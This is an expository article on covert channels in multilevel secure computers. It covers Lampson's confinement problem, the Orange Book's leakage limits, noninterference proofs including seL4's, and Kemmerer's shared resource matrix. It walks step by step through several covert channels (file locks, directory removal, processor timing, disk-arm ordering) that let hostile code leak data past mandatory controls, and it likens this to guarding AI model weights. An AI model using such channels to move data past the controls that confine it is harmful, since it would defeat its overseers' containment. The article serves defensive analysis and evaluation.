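# Covert channel analysis and the bit-rate limits used to judge trusted computer systems

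## The confinement problem and what counts as a covert channel

A covert channel is a path by which one program passes information to another through some part of a computer that was not designed to carry messages, such as a table that fills up, an error code, or the time a busy processor takes to answer. The subject grew out of efforts to protect classified data on computers shared by people with different clearances. Computer scientists named the problem in the early 1970s. In 1983 the United States Department of Defense published its standard for grading computer systems, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It included guidance on how many bits per second a covert channel might leak before an evaluator should object. Anyone who guards the weights of a large AI model, the numbers that make up the trained system, now faces a similar question about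 how much leakage is too much if some is unavoidable.

### Security levels and the Trojan horse

A computer that holds classified data for many users assigns a security level to every file and a clearance to every user. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) describes the simplest scheme, in which the levels, from lowest to highest, are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A level may also include categories, such as NATO information, so in some pairs of levels neither is higher than the other.

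Two rules then govern every process (running program). A process may not read a file above its own level ("no read up"), and it may not write to a file below its own level ("no write down"). A process with a secret clearance can therefore read secret and confidential files and write to secret and top secret ones. Both rules are part of the Bell–LaPadula model, a mathematical account of military secrecy rules. The policy is called mandatory because neither users nor their programs can change the rules. A process that holds sensitive data is called "high", and one without clearance for that data is called "low".

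The ban on writing down exists to restrict the programs a cleared officer runs. It cannot stop the officer from telling an uncleared friend what a file contains. Suppose the officer's text editor is a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job while hidden code inside it secretly works for somebody else. The editor runs with the officer's authority, so it can read whatever the officer can read, but the rule stops it from saving a copy in an unclassified file.

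The hardware and software that enforce these rules make up the trusted computing base, or TCB. Designers assume that anything outside the TCB may be hostile, because nobody could inspect every application that a large organisation runs, and a trusted system is supposed to stay safe while running uninspected programs.

The Bell–LaPadula model does not control every way information can flow. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, the security researcher Jonathan Millen recalls proving, early in his career, that an experimental kernel, the core of an operating system, satisfied the model. The kernel's designer then explained to him that a high process could use up the disk quota and that a low process could detect this. The proof was correct, but the model controls only what flows through files and other objects that the policy recognises as carriers of information, and nobody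 had thought of a disk quota as one. *Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, attributes the same limit to most access control schemes.

### Lampson's customer and service

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave the first clear statement of the problem, using a civilian setting. A customer runs someone else's program, the service, on the customer's own data, as a firm does when it feeds its salary figures to a bought-in payroll program. Even if the operating system stops the service from touching anything else, the service can still harm the customer in two ways. It may do its job badly, in which case the customer has the wrong outputs as evidence, or it may pass the data to the service's owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He required that no program,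 however written, be able to leak, even if some programs would no longer work under confinement.

To build intuition he listed ways out, numbered from 0 to 6, and sorted them into three categories.

| Leak | How the data gets out | Lampson's category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The service remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next calls it | Storage |
| 1 | The service writes a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage |
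| 2 | The service creates a temporary file, and the owner reads it before the service finishes | Storage |
| 3 | The service sends a message to one of its owner's processes | Storage |
| 4 | The service encodes the data in its bill, of which the owner gets a copy | Legitimate |
| 5 | The service opens and closes files that the owner can also open, and the file lock acts as a signal | Storage |
| 6 | The service varies its mix of computing and disk activity, and so the speed of the whole machine | Covert |

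The file-lock leak requires only that the service have permission to read files. Many systems don't let one program open a file for reading while another has it open for writing, so a program that tries to open the file and fails learns that another program has it open, which is one bit of information. Lampson's scheme uses three such files, one for data and two as clocks. The sender opens or closes the data file to represent a 1 or a 0, then opens the first clock file. When the receiver finds that clock file open, it records the bit and opens the second clock file to acknowledge it. The sender then closes its clock file, the receiver closes the other, and both are ready for the next bit.

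The machine-load leak is noisier because other users also slow the machine down. Lampson observed that this noise does not protect the customer. Encodings from information theory can get a message through as long as the service has any effect on performance, however small, though the rate may be very low.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but a program that cannot call the operating system can do almost nothing. Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call programs that the customer trusts, and required any other program it calls to be confined too. The people who write the supervisor (his word for the core of the operating system) must then list every channel and block each one. He conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

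Lampson thought storage channels were fairly easy to close once found. For the other channels he proposed masking, in which the customer decides in advance everything that the service feeds into the bill and the machine's load. He defended letting customers write their own bills by comparing it to a purchase order, in which the vendor publishes its prices, the buyer computes the total, and the vendor can refuse the order. For machine load, masking also requires enforcement, in which the supervisor makes the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity.

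Because enforcement may take a great deal of resources, the note's technical argument closes with a less demanding alternative for a customer who will accept some leakage, bounding the capacity of the covert channels. The later practice of judging systems by bits per second follows the same reasoning. Lampson gave no method for computing the bound and no figure for a tolerable leak.

Steven Lipner considered the same examples from a military perspective in his 1975 paper *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. According to the Purdue University lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner argued that the ban on writing down could close the storage channels if designers identified every object it should apply to. He expected this to be difficult but possible, with little loss of performance. To close leaks through the machine's speed, the system would have to show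 each process a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, so that a function appears to take the same time whatever anyone else is running. Lipner doubted that this could work, partly because users can check the real time on their watches. He concluded that closing these channels would reduce performance unreasonably and may be impossible wherever processes share physical resources.

Another difficulty with virtual time is that a process running alongside another can build its own clock by counting steadily in shared memory. Altering the official clock will then not mislead it.

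### How the meaning moved

Lampson reserved "covert" for leak 6, the channels "not intended for information transfer at all". Few people now use the word that narrowly. In 1977 Schaefer and colleagues applied it to the variables that record the state of a system's resources. A year later Huskamp tied it to the way a system allocates and manages resources. In 1983 Kemmerer applied it to channels that use entities people do not normally regard as data objects, such as file locks and device-busy flags. By that definition, timing channels and most of the interesting storage channels are covert.

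The Orange Book defined a covert channel by its effect, as a communication channel that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), the National Computer Security Center's handbook for developers and evaluators, gives a fuller definition from Tsai, Gligor and Chandersekaran. It starts with a mandatory policy model *M* and its implementation *I(M)* in an operating system. Two subjects of the model, *S_h* and *S_l*, correspond to the processes *I(S_h)* and *I(S_l)* in the system. A potential communication between those processes is covert if and only if *M* forbids communication between *S_h* and *S_l*.

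Defining a covert channel by policy violation makes it a relation between a machine and a policy, which is the sense that matters for judging systems. But the definition also covers any illicit path, including plain bugs. The Texas slides reject it as "too broad to be useful", and the complaint has some merit. The Center's own attempt to address this problem is discussed below.

Several neighbouring ideas need keeping apart from this one:

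- An **overt channel** is a path that designers built for moving data, such as a file, a tape or a communication line. The remedy is an access check: as *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a working paper on the Multics operating system, puts the requirement, the receiving process must have permission to see what the transmitting process created.
- **Steganography**, or information hiding, concerns parties who may talk to each other but only about certain things. They smuggle forbidden content inside permitted content, for instance in the two low-order bits of each pixel of a picture. Millen places Lampson's "legitimate" channels, the doctored bill among them, under this heading.
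- A **side channel** has no cooperating sender. An attacker who times a cryptographic operation, as Kocher did, can work out the secret key from an honest program that merely takes longer over some values than over others. Compare the Keyboard JitterBug, a device that Crowell and colleagues describe, which deliberately varies the moment at which it passes on each keystroke so that someone watching the network traffic can recover what the user typed. Both leaks travel by timing, but the JitterBug was built to send.

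Because a Trojan horse sends deliberately, it can use the best code available and repeat the message until it gets through. An evaluator measuring a covert channel therefore has to assume that the sender and receiver cooperate as well as the channel permits.

### Why the policy has to be mandatory

Many ordinary computers let the owner of a file decide who may read it, a policy security engineers call discretionary. The concept of a covert channel is of no use under such a policy. The text editor with the hidden code runs as the officer, so it can do anything the officer can do with the officer's files. It can copy a private file to a shared directory or mail it to a stranger through ordinary requests, and the operating system cannot tell whether the officer wanted that. An attacker therefore has no reason to signal through the disk quota. Discretionary controls still stop curious users from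 reading each other's private files, as long as nobody runs hostile software.

Which paths count as covert also depends on the mandatory policy. If the policy forbids information flow between two processes in either direction, every signal between them is illicit. Under multilevel rules, which allow information to flow upward, signals from the low process to the high one are authorised, even though the machine and code are the same.

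Besides leaking secrets, a covert channel can violate an integrity policy, which is meant to stop untrustworthy data from influencing trusted work. The National Computer Security Center gave the example of an accounts payable program that prints payees' names on signed cheques. A hostile version of the program could receive instructions through a covert channel from a user who has no authority over payments, then print cheques for that user's purposes.

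### Two channels, step by step

The Orange Book divides covert channels into storage channels, where the sender directly or indirectly writes a storage location and the receiver reads it, and timing channels, where the sender's use of a resource changes the response time the receiver observes.

The storage example comes from systems with an interface like UNIX. An upgraded directory is a directory with a higher security level than the directory that contains it. Only a low process can create or remove one, because both actions require writing to the low parent directory, and a high process may not write down. In UNIX, the command that removes a directory fails if the directory still holds files, and the channel uses this failure.

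1. The low process creates a high directory inside a low one.
2. To send a 1, the high process puts a file in that directory. To send a 0, it leaves the directory empty, or deletes the file that is there.
3. The low process tries to remove the directory. An error message means 1 and success means 0.
4. After a success, the low process creates the directory again, ready for the next bit.

The low process never reads a high file. It only learns whether a command it is allowed to issue succeeded or failed. Nobody else on the machine can interfere with a private directory, so every bit arrives correctly, but slowly. The Center computed a rate of about half a bit per second on one IBM personal computer. This channel would not arise in the Multics operating system, which let users remove a directory along with its contents. Changing UNIX to do the same would break programs that rely on its refusal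 to remove a directory that isn't empty.

In the timing example, two processes take turns on a single processor. The operating system limits each turn to a maximum length, the quantum, typically between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds, but a process may give up its turn early. Suppose, for illustration, that the quantum is 100 milliseconds and the two programs have agreed that 30 milliseconds of use means 0 and 80 means 1. The sender runs for the agreed time, then sleeps until its next turn, perhaps by setting an alarm call. The receiver notes when its own turn ends and when its next one begins, and works out the bit from the length of the wait. Huskamp called this the quantum-time channel. In his other version, the sender runs at a prearranged moment to send a 1 and sleeps through that moment to send a 0. The receiver can tell which because it cannot run while the sender does.

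With a suitable quantum and no other process on the machine, the receiver can decode every bit correctly. Other users' work introduces errors, and correcting them slows the channel. Adding a second processor does not close the channel, because a sender and receiver running at the same time on separate processors still compete for the path to memory. The receiver can time a fixed batch of memory operations to tell whether the sender was busy. Caches reduce that competition in ordinary use, but the two programs can deliberately fill their caches to restore it.

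### The disk arm

The examples suggest that storage channels can usually be distinguished from timing channels because their signals persist. An error code for a full disk may stay the same indefinitely, while a delay is lost if the receiver fails to notice it. A channel that Karger and Wray described in 1991, and whose discovery Millen credits to Schaefer, is harder to classify this way.

Disk drives of the period had an arm that moved across numbered cylinders of data, and operating systems often scheduled its work like an elevator. The arm served waiting requests in ascending order until none remained above it, then reversed and served requests on the way down. In this example, the low process owns cylinders 51 to 59, which the high process is allowed to read.

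1. The low process reads cylinder 55 and waits until the read is complete, which leaves the arm at a known place.
2. The high process asks for cylinder 57 to send a 1, or for cylinder 53 to send a 0.
3. The low process asks for cylinders 58 and 52 together, and notes which request finishes first.

If the high process chose 57, the arm is moving up and reaches 58 before it turns back for 52. If it chose 53, the arm is moving down and reaches 52 first.

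The disk-arm channel looks like a storage channel because the sender changes the arm's position and direction, which are stored facts about the machine, and the receiver reads them back. But the receiver does this by observing the order of two events, and order is a matter of time. Wray called it a timing channel with a storage exploitation, and Millen added that perhaps it was the reverse. The National Computer Security Center classified it as a timing channel, although the receiver never measures a duration. The Center also acknowledged that in theory there is no fundamental distinction between storage and timing channels, and kept the two names only to match the Orange Book.

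Whether a channel is classed as storage or timing can determine whether developers have to look for it, because the lowest Orange Book class that calls for covert channel analysis requires a search only for storage channels. The classification also affects the remedy. Making the system clock less precise hampers a receiver who times the wait for a processor, but not one who only compares the order of two disk reads, which doesn't require a clock.

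### Running out and counting up

Storage channels work in two main ways. In a resource-exhaustion channel, the receiver reads each bit from whether a resource has run out. Suppose the operating system keeps its list of processes in a table of fixed size. The receiver creates idle processes until the table is full. To send a 1, the sender deletes one of them, and to send a 0 it does nothing. The receiver then tries to create another process. Success means the bit is 1, and failure means it is 0.

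An event-count channel uses a number that goes up each time a certain event occurs. Many systems, for example, give each new process the next identification number in sequence. A receiver creates one process, waits, creates another, and checks whether the two numbers are consecutive to learn whether anyone else created a process in between.

A designer can slow a leak through the "table full" error by adding a delay to the error. Tables seldom fill up in normal work, so the delay barely affects ordinary users. Ordinary programs create processes all day, though, so delaying process creation would slow everyone. Assigning process identification numbers in random order is a better way to limit a leak through those numbers.

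### Channels and bugs

Under the policy-based definition, a missing access check that lets a low process read a high file would count as a covert channel. That label makes little sense, since the proper response is to repair the check. The National Computer Security Center accepted that covert channels are fundamentally flaws in how a system carries out its policy, and listed the boundary between channel and flaw as an unresolved issue. For practical use, it sorted them by how far the designer could have avoided them.

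A *fundamental* channel appears under any interpretation of the policy in any operating system. The processor-quantum channel and the channels through memory paths are fundamental because they will exist as long as processes at different levels share the hardware. A *specific* channel appears only under one system's interpretation of the policy, and the developer can give a good reason for it. The standard example is the upgraded directory, where a different rule for removing directories would eliminate the channel but break existing programs. An *unjustifiable* channel also results from one system's choices, but nobody can give a reason to keep it. The Center advised removing unjustifiable channels from any system with a mandatory policy, even one in a class too low to require covert channel analysis, but letting such lower-class systems keep their fundamental channels.

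A channel is fundamental if it comes from sharing physical parts, which is a firm criterion. The distinction between specific and unjustifiable channels depends only on the developer's evidence about compatibility or performance, so an evaluator who finds that evidence weak can call the same leak a bug.

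## Noninterference: what it means for no information to leak

Jonathan Millen's proof that his kernel obeyed the Bell–LaPadula rules was sound, but the kernel still leaked information through its disk quota. Giving the quota counter a security level does not fix the leak, because a quota shared by high and low processes breaks the rules under either label. If the designer labels the counter low, high processes cannot create files, because each new file changes the counter and so writes down. If the designer labels it high, the system cannot tell a low process that the disk is full. Designers therefore leave such variables unlabelled inside the trusted computing base (TCB), where a Bell–LaPadula proof does not cover them.

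McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, traces the weakness to the model's failure to define "read" and "write". The analyst decides which operations of a real system count as each, and one who decided that nothing counts as a read could prove that a system with no protection satisfies the model. Covert channel analysis is needed partly to check whether the analyst's choice suits the system. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, adds that access rules describe a mechanism for enforcing security, so they give no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate.

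In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the goal itself, which they called noninterference. It means that a low user learns nothing about a high user by any route.

### The purge test

Their definition treats the whole TCB as a state machine. Users enter commands, each of which may change the machine's state and return an output. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists the model's assumptions: the machine holds nothing sensitive when it starts, information enters only through commands, and users learn things only through outputs.

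Take a high user X and a low user Y. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users, ending with a command from Y, and write *Y(w)* for the output Y gets from that last command. Write *w/X* for the same sequence after deleting, or purging, every command from X. Then X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such *w*,

*Y(w)* = *Y(w/X)*.

X does not interfere with Y if Y gets the same outputs as if X had never used the machine. Y's commands may still change X's outputs, so if X is a high user and Y a low one, Y can send reports to X. A multilevel system meets the definition if each process interferes only with processes at its own level or above.

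### A disk with room for one file

Suppose a high user and a low user share a disk that can hold only one file. Each can create a file or delete their own. The machine has three states, and the table gives the next state after each command, along with the answer Low gets when trying to create a file.

| Current state | High creates | High deletes | Low creates | Low deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
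| Empty | High's file | Empty | Low's file, "done" | Empty |
| High's file | High's file | Empty | High's file, "disk full" | High's file |
| Low's file | Low's file | Low's file | Low's file, "disk full" | Empty |

Neither user opens the other's file. Let *w* be "High creates, Low creates", starting from an empty disk. Low's answer is "disk full". Purging High's command leaves "Low creates", and Low's answer is then "done". The answers differ, so the machine fails the test, and High can send one bit per round by creating a file or doing nothing.

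Suppressing the error, so that the machine always answers "done" but stores nothing when High has the space, would only delay the leak by one command if Low can read back its own file. Low's next answer would no longer depend on what High did. But after "High creates, Low creates, Low reads", the file is missing, whereas in the purged sequence it is there. The definition rules out this design because it covers every sequence of commands, while a check of Low's next answer alone would miss the leak.

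Giving each user a separate space for one file fixes the problem. The machine now has four states, since each space may be full or empty, and Low gets "disk full" only if Low's own space is taken. That depends only on Low's commands, which purging leaves untouched, so *Y(w)* and *Y(w/X)* are equal for every sequence. However, one user's space may sit idle while the other user runs out.

### The unwinding theorem

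Nobody can check every sequence of commands on a real kernel one by one, because there is no limit to their length. In 1984 Goguen and Meseguer published a theorem that reduces the task to checking single commands. They called the technique unwinding. In Rushby's version, the analyst first decides which states look alike to Low, and then proves three properties:

1. Output consistency: if two states look alike to Low, any command from Low returns the same output in both.
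2. Step consistency: if two states look alike to Low and the same command is applied to each, the resulting states also look alike to Low.
3. Local respect for the policy: a command from High leaves the machine in a state that looks to Low just like the one before it.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose two copies of the machine start in the same state, and one receives the full sequence *w* while the other receives *w/X*. When Low enters a command, both copies carry it out, and step consistency keeps them looking alike to Low. When High enters one, only the first copy carries it out, and local respect ensures that Low sees no change. By induction, the copies still look alike when Low enters the final command, so output consistency makes the two answers equal.

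For the repaired disk, the analyst would treat two states as alike if Low's own space is full in both or empty in both. All the properties hold, because High's commands never touch that space, Low's commands change it in the same way whatever High has stored, and the answers depend on nothing else. For the shared disk, no way of choosing which states are alike satisfies all the properties. High can turn "Empty" into "High's file" with one command, so local respect requires treating those states as alike. But Low gets "done" in one and "disk full" in the other, so output consistency requires treating them as different.

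To prove noninterference for a kernel, the analyst usually assigns each internal variable a security level. Two states then count as the same to Low if they agree on every variable at or below Low's level. The proof must show that Low's outputs depend only on these variables, that High's commands cannot change them, and that variables hidden from Low cannot influence them later. Analysts used this approach to look for covert channels in the design of LOCK, a high-security kernel.

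The analyst must choose which states to treat as alike, because the theorem does not specify them. Rushby proves that a suitable choice exists for every secure system under an ordinary multilevel policy, but the analyst still has to find it. In his retrospective, Millen recalls that analysts who missed the best choice got "formal flows", reports of leaks that did not exist.

### Where the definition fits badly

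An encryption device takes secret text and sends out ciphertext for anyone to see. Changing the text changes the ciphertext, so the device fails the purge test even if nobody can break the cipher. Ordinary system messages also fail it, including McLean's examples of messages about free storage and device status. Removing all such messages can slow a system more than its owners will accept, so the owners may allow the information flow and monitor it.

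One response is to change the policy so that information may flow down only through a trusted component. Rushby uses a network encryption controller as his example. Messages arrive on its secret side. Their bodies must pass through the encryption unit, while their headers, which network switches have to read, go through a bypass. The secret side may affect the public side only through those two components. A simple purge cannot express this, because it must either delete all of the secret side's commands or keep them all. Haigh and Young's modified purge solves the problem by keeping a command from the secret side only if a later action by the encryption unit or the bypass could have carried its effect across. The resulting property, intransitive noninterference, restricts the route information takes but not what the trusted component lets through, so a bypass that copied whole messages into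 the headers would still satisfy it.

The definition can also be too weak, because it protects only what high users type in. A program that generates cryptographic keys may start from a low input and produce a highly secret output. McLean points out that a system could copy every key to a low-level output without violating noninterference, because there are no high inputs to purge. The LOCK developers added a separate access control model because of this problem. McLean's remedy is to count the key-generating program as a high input.

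The basic model also records the order of commands and outputs but not their timing, and this gap matters more for covert channels. If High's activity makes Low's command take 80 milliseconds instead of 30 but does not change the answer, *Y(w)* and *Y(w/X)* are equal. The proof therefore does not cover many of the timing channels described earlier, including the processor-quantum channel, unless the analyst builds time into the machine and counts it among Low's outputs.

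### Nondeducibility and loaded dice

Noninterference as originally defined also assumes a deterministic machine, whose outputs depend only on the commands. In 1986 David Sutherland proposed a different property, nondeducibility, which can be applied to systems with random behaviour. It requires that Low can never use what it observes to rule out a possible sequence of high inputs.

In the stream cipher example in Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, one high user writes a message and another generates a random string of bits. The system combines them with exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, and sends the result to Low. Any message could have produced any ciphertext, given the right string, so the system satisfies nondeducibility. It fails noninterference because changing the message changes what Low receives.

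Nondeducibility gives the more sensible answer here, but it ignores probabilities. Suppose each bit of the "random" string is 0 with probability 99%. Low can then read the ciphertext as though it were the message and get about 99 bits in every 100 right. The system still satisfies nondeducibility, because every message remains possible.

McLean found the same problem in a generalisation of noninterference to nondeterministic systems. A system whose low terminal prints either what a high user typed or a random string of characters would satisfy this definition, although anyone reading the screen would soon learn secrets. He also showed that nondeducibility cannot distinguish information flowing up from information flowing down. If a low user picks a number and a high user must then pick a different one, the system fails because the low user can rule out one high input, although the information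 passed from the low user to the high user.

### Zero capacity

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, so a system with no leak ought to have a capacity of zero. Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* examines how closely zero capacity matches noninterference. It treats the machine as a channel whose input is everything user X enters between two of user Y's observations and whose output is what Y then observes, with the other users' commands acting as noise.

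If X is noninterfering with Y, and X's commands are statistically independent of everyone else's, the channel from X to Y carries no information. This is because noninterference makes Y's output a function of the other users' commands only, and if those are independent of X's, so is the output.

The reverse does not hold. Millen's counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, and three users. Any command from any user flips the state, and Y can read it. X plainly interferes, since a single flip by X changes 0 to 1. But if the third user, Z, flips the state an unpredictable number of times, odd or even with equal chance, Y's reading is as likely to be 0 as 1 whatever X does. The capacity is zero. In general, Millen found it to be

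*C* = 1 − *H(q)* bits per observation,

where *q* is the probability that the other users together enter an even number of commands, and *H(q)* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain that is. If Z does nothing and Y keeps track of its own commands, *q* is 0 or 1 and X can send a full bit each time.

The same calculation applies to the stream cipher, with the random string in place of Z. The capacity is zero if each bit of the string is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Nondeducibility does not distinguish this string from one whose bits are each 0 with probability 99%, even though the capacity is then about 0.92 bits per bit of ciphertext, nearly as much as with no encryption.

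So unlike noninterference, a zero capacity may depend on how other users behave. As Millen notes, noninterference amounts to assuming that the attacker knows or controls what everyone else does. This assumption is pessimistic but often right for an evaluator, because the noise can disappear when the system is quiet or a third user cooperates.

Independence also fails if High can see the noise before acting, as Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson pointed out in 1990. Suppose a machine shows High a random bit, takes a bit from High, and sends Low the exclusive-or of the two. If High ignores the random bit, this is a perfect cipher. But a Trojan horse can enter the exclusive-or of its message bit and the random bit. The random bit then cancels out, and Low receives the message without error. Nondeducibility still holds, because every high input remains possible given what Low received, yet the machine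 leaks one bit per step. Wittbold and Johnson proposed strengthening nondeducibility so that Low cannot rule out any high *strategy*, meaning any rule for choosing inputs based on what High has seen so far.

Ruling things out is still a matter of possibility, and a full definition needs probabilities. McLean's Flow Model supplies them with the condition

*p*(*L_t* | *H_s*, *L_s*) = *p*(*L_t* | *L_s*).

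Here *L_t* stands for the values Low can observe at time *t*, and *H_s* and *L_s* for the complete histories of high and low values before then. The condition requires that knowing the high history not improve a prediction of *L_t* made from the whole low history. The loaded cipher fails this test, but a properly random one passes if the analyst counts the key as noise. If the values include the computing time and other resources that users can detect, the condition also covers timing channels.

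McLean warned that statistics alone can still mislead. Some systems write each piece of low data to a high audit file before making it visible to Low, so that nobody can read the data and then crash the machine before it is recorded. The high file then predicts the low one perfectly, although nothing has leaked. Taking the low history into account helps, because the data came from there, but he did not claim that this solves every such case. James Gray developed the approach for state machines with random transitions in 1991. Under his property, often called probabilistic noninterference, the probabilities of what Low observes do not depend on how the high users behave. He proved that this implies zero flow in the information-theoretic sense.

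### The proof for seL4

For decades, analysts applied noninterference mainly to models and specifications, so the actual program could differ from the model. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) presented a machine-checked proof of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C code in seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is an operating system core that keeps only the most basic functions, such as memory control and message passing, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. The proof assumes that all of those programs are hostile and work together.

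The system is divided into partitions, each with its own memory and programs, and a policy defines which partitions may send information to which. Because the permitted flows may be intransitive, Murray and colleagues used a variant of intransitive noninterference called nonleakage. It concerns two runs of the kernel whose starting states agree on the scheduler and on everything a given partition may learn, but differ elsewhere. After the same number of steps, that partition's contents must be the same in both runs.

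Nonleakage hides what other partitions do during their turns, but not the fact that they have run. The kernel runs partitions on a fixed timetable that everyone is allowed to know, so it would make no sense to purge another partition's turns as if they had never happened.

The team did most of the work on an abstract specification of the kernel, about 5,000 lines long. An earlier proof, which took around 25 person-years, had already shown that the C code does only what the specification allows. But code can follow a secure specification and still leak secrets. If the specification leaves a choice open, the code may make that choice based on a secret, and an attacker who sees the result learns something about the secret. The team therefore had to remove every open choice that user programs could observe. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, and the information-flow proofs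 took another 26.

The proof exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. A capability is an unforgeable token that grants access to an object, and the kernel deletes an object when its last capability disappears. The effect of one partition deleting its capability therefore depends on whether another partition still holds one. The team closed this channel by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of each capability that crosses a partition boundary, where no partition can reach it. The kernel also failed to isolate one partition's device interrupts from another's, so a secure configuration must turn off all interrupts except the timer's, and device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead. These restrictions apply to how the system is set up, and the team changed the C code only to add the partition scheduler and make one minor simplification.

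The result rests on assumptions about everything beneath the C code:

- The compiler, the hardware, the boot code and 450 lines of assembly language are correct.
- The machine has one processor, and no device can write directly to memory without going through it.
- The initial setup gives each partition only the access that the policy allows.

The hardware assumption can hide a storage channel. If somebody moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching between partitions, a high partition could use them to pass data to a low one. The proof might still succeed, because its model of the machine would not include those registers.

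The theorem covers almost no timing channels, because the model represents time only as ticks of the timer. Murray and colleagues name several that certainly exist in the kernel they verified. Partitions share caches, so one can slow another's memory accesses. A partition can also make a system call just before its turn ends. Interrupts are off while the kernel runs, so the next partition starts late and can measure the delay. Refusing system calls near the end of a turn would close that channel, given a reliable bound on how long the kernel can take. The team left such measures to whoever deploys the system, because each one reduces performance. They argued that nobody can fully prevent timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best one can expect is to reduce their bandwidth to suit the risk.

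Later work soon weakened some of the other assumptions. Murray and Sewell (2013) reported that the security theorems now applied to the kernel's compiled binary, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. The broader account by Klein, Andronick and colleagues includes that result and a sound analysis of the binary's worst-case execution time. A rule against late system calls needs this kind of bound.

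Timing channels took longer to address. In 2023 Robert Sison and colleagues published a machine-checked definition of what it would mean for an operating system to use a technique called time protection to prevent timing channels through shared hardware such as caches. They proved that a generic model of an operating system meets this definition, but not that the code of a working kernel does.

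## How covert channels are found

Few systems have a machine-checked proof like seL4's, and even that proof does not cover most timing channels. Developers of other systems have to search for covert channels. The Orange Book requires "a thorough search" but prescribes no method. The National Computer Security Center added that evaluators should reject any ad hoc, undocumented method that they cannot repeat on test cases of their own choosing.

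The Center described each channel as a triple: a variable inside the TCB, the calls a sender can use to alter it, and the calls a receiver can use to view it. For a shared disk, the variable is the amount of free space. The altering calls create and delete files, and the viewing calls include any that can fail because the disk is full. A search should identify the calls as well as the variable, because a developer must know where in the TCB to add code to slow or log the channel.

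### The shared resource matrix

In 1983 Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, offered a procedure that works on a plain English description, a formal specification or program code. He illustrated it with a toy system that has eight calls for handling files. Four of them are enough to follow the method:

- Write changes a file's contents, provided that the calling process has locked the file.
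- Lock reserves a file for writing. It works only if the caller has write access, nobody has locked the file, and nobody has it open.
- Open starts reading a file. It works only if the caller has read access and nobody has locked the file.
- File-locked tells a caller with write access whether the file is locked.

A call has no effect if its conditions do not hold. The three relevant attributes of a file are whether it is locked, which process locked it, and its in-use set, the list of processes that have it open.

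The analyst makes a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each call. An R (reference) means the call's behaviour depends on the attribute, and an M (modify) means the call can change it. In an English description of a call, words such as "if" and "checks" point to an R, while "set" and "replace" point to an M.

| Attribute | Write | Lock | Open | File-locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
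| Locked | R | R, M | R | R |
| In-use set | (R) | R | R, M | (R) |
| Locked by | R | M | | |

The entries in brackets come from a step called transitive closure, which finds indirect references. File-locked reads only the lock, but the lock's state depends on whether an earlier Lock call succeeded, and that call read the in-use set. File-locked's result can therefore reveal information about who had the file open. To find such cases, the analyst takes each R and looks for an M elsewhere in its row. Every attribute that the modifying call references gets an R in the original column. The analyst repeats this until no new entries appear. Kemmerer noted that a computer can do this step, since it does not depend on how the system is described.

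Only rows with both an R and an M can support a storage channel. All three rows pass here, but in the full example the processes' access rights drop out because no call changes them. For the remaining rows, the analyst imagines one process changing the attribute and another using each call to detect the change, and gives each case a label:

- L: the policy already lets these two processes communicate, so the channel adds nothing.
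- N: the receiver learns nothing useful.
- S: the sender and the receiver are the same process.
- P: this is a potential covert channel.

Kemmerer's labels for the entries above are as follows.

| Attribute the sender changes | Write | Lock | Open | File-locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | S | P | L | P |
| In-use set | N | P | N | N |
| Locked by | S | – | – | – |

With all eight calls in the matrix, indirect references fill the dashes as well, but none of them gets a P.

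Write is marked S because it succeeds only for the process that locked the file, and that process already knows it did so. Open is marked L in the top row because a sender who can lock the file has write access and a receiver who can open it has read access, so the sender could write the message into the file. Two processes that have write access but not read access cannot communicate that way, but they can still signal through the lock, so the top row has two Ps.

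The P in the second row leads to a less obvious channel. Suppose a high process may read a file, and a low process may write to it but not read it.

1. To send a 1, the high process opens the file. To send a 0, it does nothing.
2. The low process tries to lock the file.
3. The low process calls File-locked. If the file is not locked, the attempt failed because somebody has the file open, and the bit is 1. If it is locked, the bit is 0.
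4. The low process unlocks the file if necessary, the high process closes it, and both are ready for the next bit.

Kemmerer pointed out that the pair could use many files at once to send data faster.

The matrix shows that both processes can reach the same attribute, that the sender can change it, and that the receiver can detect the change. A working channel also needs some way to start the two processes and keep them in step, possibly through another, slower channel. Finding a way to do this takes what Kemmerer called "imagination and insight".

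His test for timing channels adds a shared clock and requires that the sender be able to vary how long the receiver takes to notice a change. His example adds a call that lets a process give up the processor early. This puts an M in the "current process" row, which had only Rs before. That row is useless as a storage channel, because a process that reads it learns only that it is running. But a process with a clock can measure how long it waited for its turn, which gives the processor-quantum channel again. The matrix identifies only the attribute, so the analyst has to think of measuring the wait.

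Kemmerer had already used the method on a real product, a secure network front end with a proprietary design. The fastest channel he found could carry 5,000 bits per second in the worst case, though 20 bits per second was more typical. The designers changed the product to block or slow the channels.

### Covert flow trees

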